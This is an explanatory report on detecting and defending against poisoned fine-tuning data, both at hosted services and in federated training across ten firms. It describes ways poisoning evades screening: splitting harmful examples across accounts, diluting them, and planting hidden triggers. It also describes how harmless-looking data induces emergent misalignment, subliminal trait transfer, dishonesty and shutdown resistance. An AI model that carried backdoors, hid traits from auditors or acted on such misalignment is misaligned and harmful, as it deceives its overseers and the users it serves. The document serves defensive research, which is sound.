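A random sample of 300 examples has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful example if 1% of the data are harmful, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% are. At 0.1%, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of finding one. These figures are for a very large file. The chances are slightly better in a file of 5,000, because the auditor never draws the same example twice. The figures hold only if the auditor recognises a harmful example on reading it.

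Sampling works well for estimating how much of a file is harmful, but it is a poor defence against poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Each honest firm that joins the pool lowers that share, which makes the poisoned examples harder to find by sampling. If 250 of the firms' 5,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 300 is practically certain to include one. If 250 of 100,000 are poisoned, the chance falls to 53%, although the backdoor may work just as well.

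Screening every example doesn't have this weakness, since the detector is as likely to catch a given example in a large file as in a small one. But the number of false flags grows with the size of the file. At a 1% false-flag rate, 100,000 clean examples produce about 1,000 false flags, and a reviewer would have to find the 250 among them.

### Patterns across accounts and companies

Each of these checks covers only one job at a time. The provider that rejects files of 5,000 examples with more than 70 flags would almost certainly reject one file with 50 harmful examples. But if ten accounts each upload a file with five harmful examples, each file gets about 55 flags, well under the limit.

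Adding up the flags would provide only limited evidence. The ten files together would have about 547 flags, compared with an expected 500 for ten clean files, and a difference of 47 is only about twice the normal chance variation. The content of the flagged examples is better evidence. False flags should cover unrelated subjects, such as burnt fingers and angry customers, while the 50 harmful examples may all concern the same subject or share unusual phrases. Similarity of this kind exposed the distillation campaigns against Anthropic.

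To make such comparisons, a provider has to keep more than a verdict from each job. It could store the files, or only fingerprints of them, which are short codes computed from the examples. An ordinary fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single letter, so the provider would need a kind that stays similar when the text does. These codes may reveal something about the text, so a customer with confidential data could object to them. AWS takes an intermediate approach for models in use. Under the June version of its rules, it uses the classifiers' results to identify recurring behaviour but does not store the requests and replies.

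The provider would also want to know which accounts belong together. Shared payment cards, phone numbers, devices and internet addresses are obvious clues, as are accounts opened on the same day that upload files of the same size. But colleagues share cards and students share networks, and a service with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million possible pairs. If a linking method wrongly connects one unrelated pair in a million, it produces about 50 false links, perhaps more than there are real conspiracies. Because a link may be false, it shouldn't be enough to close an account, so somebody has to investigate each one.

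If an actor divides the work between companies, neither company can do this alone. Even a single product may involve two companies. When a customer fine-tunes Claude on Bedrock, AWS runs the service, but Anthropic made the model and knows most about its weaknesses. Under the June rules, AWS may share the classifiers' results with model makers, but not the requests or replies. Under the October rules for models with longer storage, the makers don't get the stored traffic either. Anthropic might therefore learn that a certain kind of violation has become more common without seeing an example.

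Competitors who wanted to share warnings would first have to agree on what to exchange, such as details of suspended accounts, fingerprints of rejected files, or descriptions of suspicious patterns. They would need rules on how sure a company must be before it reports a customer, and a way for customers to correct mistakes, because one false report could shut a firm out of every service. They would probably also have to change their contracts. Thinking Machines Lab, for instance, treats customers' confidential data sets as confidential information and limits access to staff and contractors who need it. It may share data about how customers use the service, but only in aggregated form or without identifying details, which would be of little use to another provider trying to find the same customer. Where California's privacy law applies, its terms also restrict combining one customer's personal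 data with personal data from other sources.

Companies already cooperate in this way against images of child sexual abuse. AWS looks for such images on Bedrock, partly by comparing images with fingerprints of known ones, and may report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house. Fingerprinting works because the same images circulate repeatedly and their harm is not in dispute. Fine-tuning data is harder to match because an actor can reword the examples for every upload. It is also harder to judge, since a file about weaknesses in industrial equipment, for example, may come from a criminal or a security firm.

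### When the provider hands over the weights

OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform have been unable to start. On 2 July, OpenAI also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that Indeed adapted.

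OpenAI's stated reasons were demand and cost, not safety. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. Fewer customers needed fine-tuning because they could get what they wanted more cheaply and quickly by writing better prompts. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, gave similar reasons but added that fine-tuning was risky as well as expensive for both vendors and users. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, said that a few specialised companies train models more than ever, with their own experts and hardware, while everyone else has stopped.

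Sawers lists Google's Gemini and, on Bedrock, Claude among the closed models that companies can still fine-tune through a hosted service. Three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft (2026) was still expanding its own service, which let customers train OpenAI's o4-mini from more than 13 regions. But if Voss is right, much of the remaining fine-tuning happens on hardware where no outside provider screens the data.

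Customers who leave OpenAI can also fine-tune open-weight models through other services, many of which let them download the trained weights. Together AI's customers upload a data set, and the company trains an adapter that they can download and run on a local machine, according to Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers. The cloud company Crusoe returns the weights in a standard format that customers can use anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*. Tinker's customers may download the weights of certain open models together with their own changes.

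Until the download, these services can make all the checks that Azure makes. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines Lab argues that hosted fine-tuning is less risky than publishing a model's weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access. This argument holds only until a customer downloads the fine-tuned model.

The remaining control is a contract. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits anyone who downloads its model weights from using them for weapons, fraud, surveillance and many other purposes, or from removing their built-in safeguards. Customers who build a product on the model are responsible for what their users do with it. The company provides an address for reporting incidents and will probably depend on those reports, because it has no other regular way to notice a breach.

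A provider that hands over the weights also removes an obstacle to distributed misuse, because a customer with ten accounts can download ten adapters and combine them elsewhere. Since the provider can't take a downloaded model back, failing to link the accounts or detect a harmful example before the download matters more than it would for a hosted model.

Strict screening at such a service matters mainly for the largest open-weight models, since customers can train smaller ones on their own machines. A service can also keep useful records. Crusoe, for example, links every finished model to the exact data and settings that produced it, as a convenience for engineers. This could also help someone investigating a harmful copy of a model, provided that Crusoe still had the record and the investigator could tell which job the copy came from.

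## Can training data that look harmless produce a harmful model?

Yes, and screening that judges examples one at a time can't rule this out, however good it is. Whether the finished model is harmful depends on the base model and the whole data set, so the same example may be harmless in one data set and help cause damage in another.

### Two harmless sets with a harmful union

Suppose two appliance firms contribute training files A and B. If a detector examines each example by itself and flags nothing in either file, it will flag nothing in the merged file, which contains the same examples. The merged file can still produce a harmful model. Suppose A and B each push the base model's behaviour by 0.6 in the same bad direction, and the model misbehaves once the total exceeds 1. A model trained on either file alone behaves well, but a model trained on both reaches 1.2 and misbehaves.

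The result also depends on where the base model starts. A model that starts at 0.5 would misbehave after training on A alone. A third firm's file might shift the model by −0.6 and make the merged file harmless again, just as adding a few refusals can repair a damaged model.

In a real model, the effects of training examples don't simply add up, and the model can also learn what the examples imply together. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could then answer whether the coin was biased, although a single flip gives almost no evidence of bias.

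*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying case. The training data included 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for the favourite composer. Many people like Wagner, but hardly anyone except Hitler fits all 90 answers. After training on these answers and 3,000 ordinary examples, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question included the formatting instruction that the 90 had shared. With that instruction, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to a set of general questions were malicious or otherwise misaligned.

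If ten firms each held nine of these answers, an inspector at any one firm would have little to find. A provider with the merged file could examine all 90 together, but nobody can do that in a federated run, so ten honest and competent inspectors may all find nothing wrong.

### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones, is the best-known example of harm that goes beyond the content of the data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

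The fine-tuned GPT-4o then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it also suggested violence as a way to make quick money. The often-quoted 20% rate of such answers comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is probably the fairer figure. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) names GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model, as the most affected models.

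Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users said they needed insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not show the broad misbehaviour, and neither did models trained on secure code. The researchers attributed the difference to the intent that the data implied, since someone who slips faulty code to an unsuspecting user probably has bad intentions, while someone who gives it to a teacher on request need not. A detector that examined only the code could not have distinguished the two sets of insecure examples.

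Dubiński and colleagues found that the control can also lead to misaligned answers. They repeated it with GPT-4.1 and put the test questions inside a similar request for teaching material. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while a model trained on secure code almost never did. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals, where the model does harm only when asked. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) had already reported that loss after ordinary fine-tuning. Newer work offers remedies as well as explanations like Guo and colleagues'. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a remedy that changes the base model, so nobody has to see the training data. The researchers removed weights involved in producing harmful content, then fine-tuned the model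 on a general instruction set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers from Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 for harmfulness, compared with 0.30 without the removal. The benefit was much smaller for Qwen 2.5 32B, a larger model, which scored 0.15 compared with 0.22.

### Bad advice, and how much of it

Help desks are more likely to contribute advice than Python code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every data set made the model broadly misaligned. After training on wrong car advice, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and an auditor would need to know the subject well to notice it.

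The researchers explain this through personas. During pre-training a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A malicious character is more likely to give wrong advice, so training on wrong advice strengthens that character, including its other behaviour. The team found an internal feature of GPT-4o that was active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it in the models damaged by fine-tuning made them behave better. This is good evidence that the feature plays a part, though Domingues and colleagues say it is still an open question why narrow training has such broad effects.

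Pooling seems to offer some protection, because honest firms dilute the bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data in sets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once bad health advice made up 25% of a set. With insecure code, it appeared at 75%. An internal feature linked to misalignment was already rising at 5% bad data, when the usual tests still detected no misalignment.

Dilution may only hide the problem, however. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o almost never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions, but it did so 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string. If two of the ten firms supplied bad data, the shared assistant might therefore pass its tests and misbehave only with customers whose messages resemble those two firms' files. Training models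 on insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations nearly removed the effect, reducing the rate to 0.41% even with the coding cue.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. The effect appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. But knowing when to stop requires a test that detects the misbehaviour, and Dubiński and colleagues' results show how easily a test can miss it.

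### Old bird names

An expert could find the flaws in insecure code or bad advice, but some data sets without such flaws also have broad effects. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model trained to answer questions about birds with names that were correct in the 19th century but have since changed. In conversations about other subjects, the model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and named the electric telegraph as an important recent invention.

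A 19th-century speaker is more likely than a modern one to use the old bird names, so the explanation may be the same as for bad advice. A list of bird names contains nothing that a filter for harmful content would flag. An assistant that answers as if it were the 1800s is not very dangerous, but the same study also produced the Hitler answers.

Something similar has happened by accident in a commercial model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on data meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. Although Anthropic had all of the data, it discovered the effect only after release. It used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

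Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find many more such cases. They collected 6,575 data sets that read like ordinary training data but cause one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Other researchers have designed training data that evaded providers' content screening and still made a model harmful.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, the training data have no visible connection to their effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the rest. When asked for its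 favourite animal, the student now often names the owl.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model's preference for owls equals u, and the numbers it writes depend on u + v. The teacher has u = 1 and v = 0, so it has a preference for owls, and its numbers shift by 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to match the teacher's numbers. Because u and v affect the numbers equally, each training step raises both by the same amount, until u = v = 0.5. The student's numbers then match the teacher's, and its preference for owls is half as strong.

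Suppose instead that the student is a different model, whose numbers depend on v − u. It matches the teacher's numbers with u = −0.5 and v = 0.5, and ends up liking owls less. Training on the numbers passes on the trait only if the student's weights connect owls and numbers in the same way as the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for models with the same starting weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the student's first step, which goes partly in the teacher's direction if the training outputs reflect the teacher's change.

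In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue that these connections are mostly accidents of the weights and have nothing to do with the meaning of owls or numbers. They added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student. This should weaken a meaningful connection, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The result fits the earlier finding that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, and it would explain why people and AI models find nothing when they read the lists.

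Traits strongly tend to pass from teacher to student only when the two models are related, but there are exceptions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in the comparison group did, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of pre-training data, this happened in 19% of runs, with a typical gain of under one point, although one student gained 61. Skills can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters raised a related student's accuracy by up to 32.5 points, while a student built on another base model gained nothing.

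If a firm in a federated run generates its examples with a copy of the common base model that has acquired a bad trait, the shared model could pick up the trait because it comes from the same base. The firm may not even know that its copy has the trait.

The small adapters common in such runs seem to make this worse. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues corrected this in November 2026 by choosing a suitable learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each adapter, and the smallest adapter then transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights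 trained. With much more data, training all the weights transferred the trait too.

Most of these experiments used 10,000 to 30,000 examples from a single teacher, so a firm that supplies 500 would probably have little influence this way. The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named the wolf in 98% of its answers when given the opening instructions used in its training, but in only about 1% when given different ones. Subliminal learning is therefore unreliable for an attacker, but also easy to miss in a test.

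### Forecasts from reading the data

An auditor could try to predict what the whole data set would do to a model, rather than judge whether each example is harmful. Ye and colleagues gave machine-learning researchers examples from 64 of the study's data sets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each data set would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading AI model 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

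Results were worse on a harder version of the task. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters to predict whether a given data set would noticeably increase a given failure, such as deception, in a given model. The score was how often forecasters gave a higher risk to a case that went wrong than to one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

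The team's own system reached 0.80. It uses an AI model to search the data set for corrupting patterns and rate how strongly they push towards each failure. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how common the failure is and how prone the base model is to it. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, the system was right 69.7% of the time. That is a real improvement, but too weak for routine use. If 1% of data sets were harmful and the system classified both harmful and harmless ones correctly 70% of the time, only about 2% of the data sets it flagged would be harmful.

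The system also flagged suspicious examples in a public data set that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Removing them made models choose fewer bad answers in multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear.

The forecasting system has to search the whole data set, which a fine-tuning service could allow. In a federated run, each of the ten firms could run the system on its own 500 examples, but these separate forecasts, like separate inspections, would miss any harm that arises only from the combined data.

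### Trial training

A provider could also train a small or cheap model on the data first and see how it behaves. Results carry over between models to some extent. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how strongly a trained-in persona shows on the subject of the training data with how far it spreads to other subjects. The relationship found in some models explained a median of 94% of the variation in a model left out of the analysis when the persona was a flatterer, but 67% when it was an unsafe one.

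A trial on a small model can still miss the harm. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, insecure code produced consistent misalignment only in the largest open-weight models, so a trial on a small one would probably have missed it. A trial on a different base model would usually miss subliminal learning, for the reason the toy example shows. Chen and colleagues also tried forecasting from the results of weaker models trained on the same data, but their own system did better without those results.

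With many contributors, the trial must also use everyone's data together. Ten firms can form 1,023 groups, counting single firms, and any one group's data might produce a harmful model even if no other group's does. One trial with all ten would test the most important combination. In a federated run, though, that trial requires every firm to take part in a rehearsal of the whole project, and a dishonest firm could supply clean data for the rehearsal and different data afterwards.

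### Looking inside the base model

Some methods measure how the base model responds to the data before any training. One uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a trait such as flattery corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Software can find this direction from a plain description of the trait. An auditor then screens a data set by running it through the base model and measuring how far the activations point in this direction.

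This method had limited success in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which used vectors for eight traits to compare two ways of teaching a model seven false facts. Only the flattery vector distinguished the two sets of training texts for every fact, and even that difference was hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment. The method also covers only traits chosen in advance, and an auditor with a vector for deception would not have thought to add one for living in the 19th century.

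Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average the activations over a data set, add this average to the base model's activations while it answers test questions, and see how the answers change. This took about a fifth of the computing time of real fine-tuning. They tried it on data that secretly gave the model Qwen3-14B a preference, and in which both a keyword search and an AI reader had found nothing:

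| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three cases, badly underestimated the effect for Reagan, and was wrong about New York. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer couldn't tell which result was best.

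Still, many parties can compute an average together. Each firm could run its own examples through the base model and send only the average, and the coordinator could combine the ten averages the same way it combines updates. The result would equal the average over the merged file, which nobody has seen. But the coordinator would have to trust the firms' figures, and the base model's owner would have to let the firms see the model's activations. Averages also hide small numbers of poisoned examples. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, they contribute 0.25% of the average. The study did not test mixtures of normal and harmful data.

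### Tracing behaviour to its source

If a model already behaves badly, an investigator can try to identify the training examples responsible. One family of methods calculates how training on each example would change the weights, and compares that with the change that makes the bad behaviour more likely. Examples with a closer match get a higher influence score. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes checking such a ranking by removing the highest-scoring examples, training again, and seeing whether the model improves.

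*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that these scores do identify data that lead to more or less misalignment. But the researchers could not explain what made the influential examples special, and the top examples differed from model to model. The scores also don't measure how examples interact. Files A and B from the start of this section would each score 0.6, and removing either would prevent the harm, so the scores would not identify one firm as the culprit.

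The method needs the model's weights and every training example. A fine-tuning service has both if it kept the files. A federated coordinator would have to ask each firm to score its own examples, and the firm that caused the damage has the most reason to report low scores. Hadley and Gultepe note that subliminal learning adds a further difficulty. Even an investigator who traced a model's behaviour to the right examples might find a list of numbers, with no visible reason why they had caused it.

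## What can a coordinator learn when only model updates are shared?

In a federated run, the coordinator receives a list of numbers from each of the ten appliance firms but none of their help-desk replies. Each list records how training on one firm's data changed the weights, so it carries traces of that data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from phone keyboards. A model that predicts the next word commonly has some weights that belong to a single word, and training changes them only if that word occurs in the text. Anyone who sees the update can therefore list the words that the phone's owner recently typed.

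It is harder to tell from an update whether the data were harmful. The coordinator can compare the ten updates with one another or with updates it knows came from harmful data. It can also ignore the separate updates and repair the combined model.

### Five numbers and three rules

Plain averaging gives no protection against a malicious contributor. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single contributor who knows the other updates can push a weighted average to any value by sending an update that outweighs the rest. Even so, *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes averaging as the only rule that federated applications use in practice. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of unusual updates.

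Suppose five firms have equal shares, and look at a single weight. The four honest firms' training raises it by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, while a dishonest firm reports an increase of 6.0. The average is 2.06, almost twice the honest firms' own average of 1.08. Three other rules stay much closer to the honest value:

- The *median* is the middle value, 1.1.
- The *trimmed mean* leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Without 0.9 and 6.0, it is 1.13.
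- *Krum* picks the update whose nearest neighbours are closest to it, in this case 1.0.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, apply the median and the trimmed mean to each weight separately. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, instead compares updates across all their weights and selects one to use whole. The coordinator must assume a maximum number f of bad updates among the n it receives. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. Suppose five updates to a single weight are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 6.0, and the coordinator assumes that at most one is bad. Each score then uses two neighbours. The update of 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while the other honest updates score between 0.05 and 0.13 and the 6.0 scores 46.1.

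All three rules need an honest majority. If three of the five firms are dishonest and report 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2, while the two honest ones report 0.9 and 1.0, the median and Krum do even worse than the average:

| Rule | One dishonest firm in five | Three dishonest firms in five |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.06 | 4.04 |
| Median | 1.10 | 6.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 4.37 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 6.10 |

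Krum's guarantee holds only if 2f + 2 is smaller than n, where n is the number of members and f is the number of dishonest ones. Among ten firms, it therefore covers at most three dishonest ones. A single dishonest firm could break this condition by inventing six extra members, which would let it submit seven of the 16 updates.

The rules also assume that honest updates resemble one another. The proofs by Yin and colleagues and by Blanchard and colleagues both assume that every honest party draws its data from the same source, which real firms don't do. If the 6.0 had come from the only honest firm that sells gas boilers, the rules would have discarded what the other firms wanted to learn from it. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that robust rules can perform worse when contributors' data differ. With three dishonest firms in ten, Krum's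 proof requires honest updates to deviate from their common average by less than about a ninth of that average's size.

Even an ideal rule can't remove a dishonest minority's influence entirely. For a class of simple training problems, Yin and colleagues show that the error of any rule is at least of the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where m is the number of contributors, n is now the number of examples each one has, and α is the dishonest share. More contributors shrink the second term but not the first. A false value that lies within the ordinary spread of honest ones looks like any other, and only more data per firm makes that spread narrower.

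### Three harmful contributors in ten

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested robust rules in a setting much like that of the ten firms. Ten contributors with 500 examples each fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B with adapters. Training lasted 100 rounds, with three randomly chosen contributors in each. Seven contributors trained on ordinary conversations and three on examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The safety score is the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a second model judged safe.

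On one pair of honest and harmful data sets, the score was 66 without the harmful contributors and 26 with them. Krum did best of the six robust aggregation rules tested, which included the median and the trimmed mean, with a score of 28. Four of the six did worse than plain averaging.

One reason may be the small number of contributors in each round. When three of ten contributors are harmful and each round draws three at random, the harmful ones have a majority in about 18% of rounds, and no rule that follows the majority can work in those rounds. Krum needs at least five updates to guarantee anything against even one harmful update. A coordinator who collected updates from all ten contributors in every round would avoid this problem.

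But when the researchers compared the updates from ten contributors, four of them harmful, at the end of another run, the updates looked alike and did not fall into groups. Krum gave no weight to two honest contributors. The researchers suggest that honest and harmful examples differ only in their requests and teach nearly the same thing, which is to answer the user directly and in detail.

Repairing the combined model worked better. After the last round, the coordinator trained it for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. When another language model wrote these examples, the safety score rose from 26 to 84, compared with 66 for the run without harmful contributors. Examples from an existing data set raised it only to 44. Examples that the damaged model wrote itself raised it to 73 but made the model slightly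 less helpful.

The coordinator can make this repair without knowing who caused the damage, but the repair won't reveal who did. The safety test also covers the same kind of openly harmful request that the repair trains the model to refuse. A backdoor such as the dishonest firm's fraudulent repair site would probably survive, since the repair examples don't contain the trigger. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly. If the coordinator gives the finished weights to all ten firms, any of them can undo the repair with more fine-tuning.

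### A detector trained on harmful updates

*Safe-FedLLM* takes the other route and compares each update with known harmful ones. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, used almost the same setting with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their method works as follows:

1. Before the real run, the coordinator rehearses it with data of its own. Half of the simulated contributors train on harmful examples, and the coordinator keeps their updates from the first ten rounds together with labels.
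2. From each update it takes only the changes to the adapter's B matrices in the model's first layer. It scales this list of numbers to a standard length, so that only the direction of the change matters.
3. It trains a simple classifier on these lists. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned factor, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the update is harmful.
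4. In the real run, the coordinator uses these probabilities to give each contributor a trust factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the contributor's share of the average by it. If three contributors with equal amounts of data have factors of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the last one's share falls from 33% to under 3%.
5. If the average trust factor in a round is below 0.2, the coordinator skips the round.

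The researchers built three versions. The first checks only the final update that a contributor sends in a round. The second checks the adapter after each of the ten training steps that lead to that update. In the third, each contributor also trains a second adapter, called a "shadow branch", which is used only for inspection and never becomes part of the shared model.

Without harmful contributors, the safety score was 76. With three in ten it fell to 15, and the best of seven robust rules raised it only to 21. The detector with the second adapter brought it back to 77. The table gives the scores for other shares of harmful contributors:

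| Harmful contributors | Plain averaging | Final update only | Every step | Second adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | 21 | 77 | 70 | 77 |
| 3 in 10 | 15 | 66 | 76 | 77 |
| 4 in 10 | 7 | 57 | 70 | 75 |
| 5 in 10 | 8 | 74 | 68 | 75 |

The detector still works when half of the contributors are harmful, because it evaluates each update separately and doesn't need an honest majority. Some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance, such as the version that uses only final updates doing better with five harmful contributors than with four. The results were less consistent when the honest contributors had a different set of conversations. With that set, the score was 54 without harmful contributors. It fell to 5 when five of the ten contributors were harmful, and the second adapter raised it only to 42.

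### Why the detector found what comparison missed

Both teams took their honest and harmful examples from the same collections, yet one found the updates indistinguishable and the other told them apart with a simple classifier. The choice of model doesn't explain this, since robust rules also failed in Tao and colleagues' own runs on Llama. The two approaches use different criteria. A robust rule picks out the update that differs most from the others, while the detector checks for one particular kind of difference.

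Suppose an update has only two numbers. The first reflects which appliances a firm sells, and the second reflects how much its data weaken refusals. Four honest firms send (−5, 0), (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful firm sends (0, 1). The honest firms differ a lot in what they sell, and the harmful firm happens to be in the middle. Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. The harmful update scores 10 and the honest ones score 14 or 35, so Krum picks the harmful one. A classifier trained on labelled examples learns to ignore the first number and use the second, so it easily identifies the harmful update.

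The median would also handle this example because it treats the two numbers separately. In a real model, the damage is probably a small change in many weights, each within the honest firms' ordinary spread. A classifier can combine many of these small changes, provided it has been trained on which directions of change indicate harm. Tao and colleagues also plotted honest and harmful updates as separate groups, but the plotting method used the labels to find the view that separated them best.

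Comparing updates can help. On Qwen 2.5 7B, three harmful contributors reduced the safety score from 96 to 44. A robust rule called DnC, which looks for outliers along the directions in which updates vary most, raised it to 67. Two versions of the detector did worse, reaching 57 and 58, but the version with the second adapter reached 97.

### What the detector takes for granted

The detector's task was easier than a real coordinator's would be. Tao and colleagues removed overlapping examples from its training data, but the rest came from the same collections that the harmful contributors used. The dishonest appliance firm's replies, which send customers to a fraudulent site, might change the weights in quite a different direction. A coordinator would have to guess the kind of harm in advance and train the detector on examples of it.

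All contributors must also start with the same adapter weights that the coordinator used in its rehearsal, and a detector trained for one base model may not work for another. The detector becomes less precise as training goes on, because the shared model moves away from the one in the rehearsal. In the two versions without a second adapter, the researchers therefore fixed each contributor's trust factor after 20 of the 100 rounds, so later misbehaviour does not change that factor.

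Even more important, the coordinator must trust contributors to produce some of the evidence honestly. In ordinary federated training, a contributor sends one update per round. The other two versions need reports on each training step or on a second adapter, which the contributor computes on its own machine. A dishonest firm could produce these reports from a clean file while training its real update on another. The coordinator can be sure only that the final update is the one that enters the average. The second adapter also raises the memory needed for training from about 21 to 41 gigabytes in these experiments.

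In the test with three harmful contributors, the version that relies on final updates caught every harmful update but also flagged 7.5% of the honest ones. If these errors were independent, an honest firm that took part in six rounds would have a 37% chance of being flagged at least once. Averaging over several rounds reduces the effect of false flags on the trust factor, but a single flag is poor grounds for expelling a firm. Tao and colleagues don't report testing the detector against contributors who know about it and adjust their updates to it.

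A coordinator without labelled examples could use the newer screening method in *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026). The method uses only a small set of weights that rescale the signals between the model's layers. The coordinator compares each contributor's changes to these weights with the latest changes from all contributors it has seen so far. It then uses a statistical test to decide whether the current updates form one group or two, and if there are two, it keeps the more typical one. With 200 contributors, 40% of them harmful, the method outperformed six others on three types of language model.

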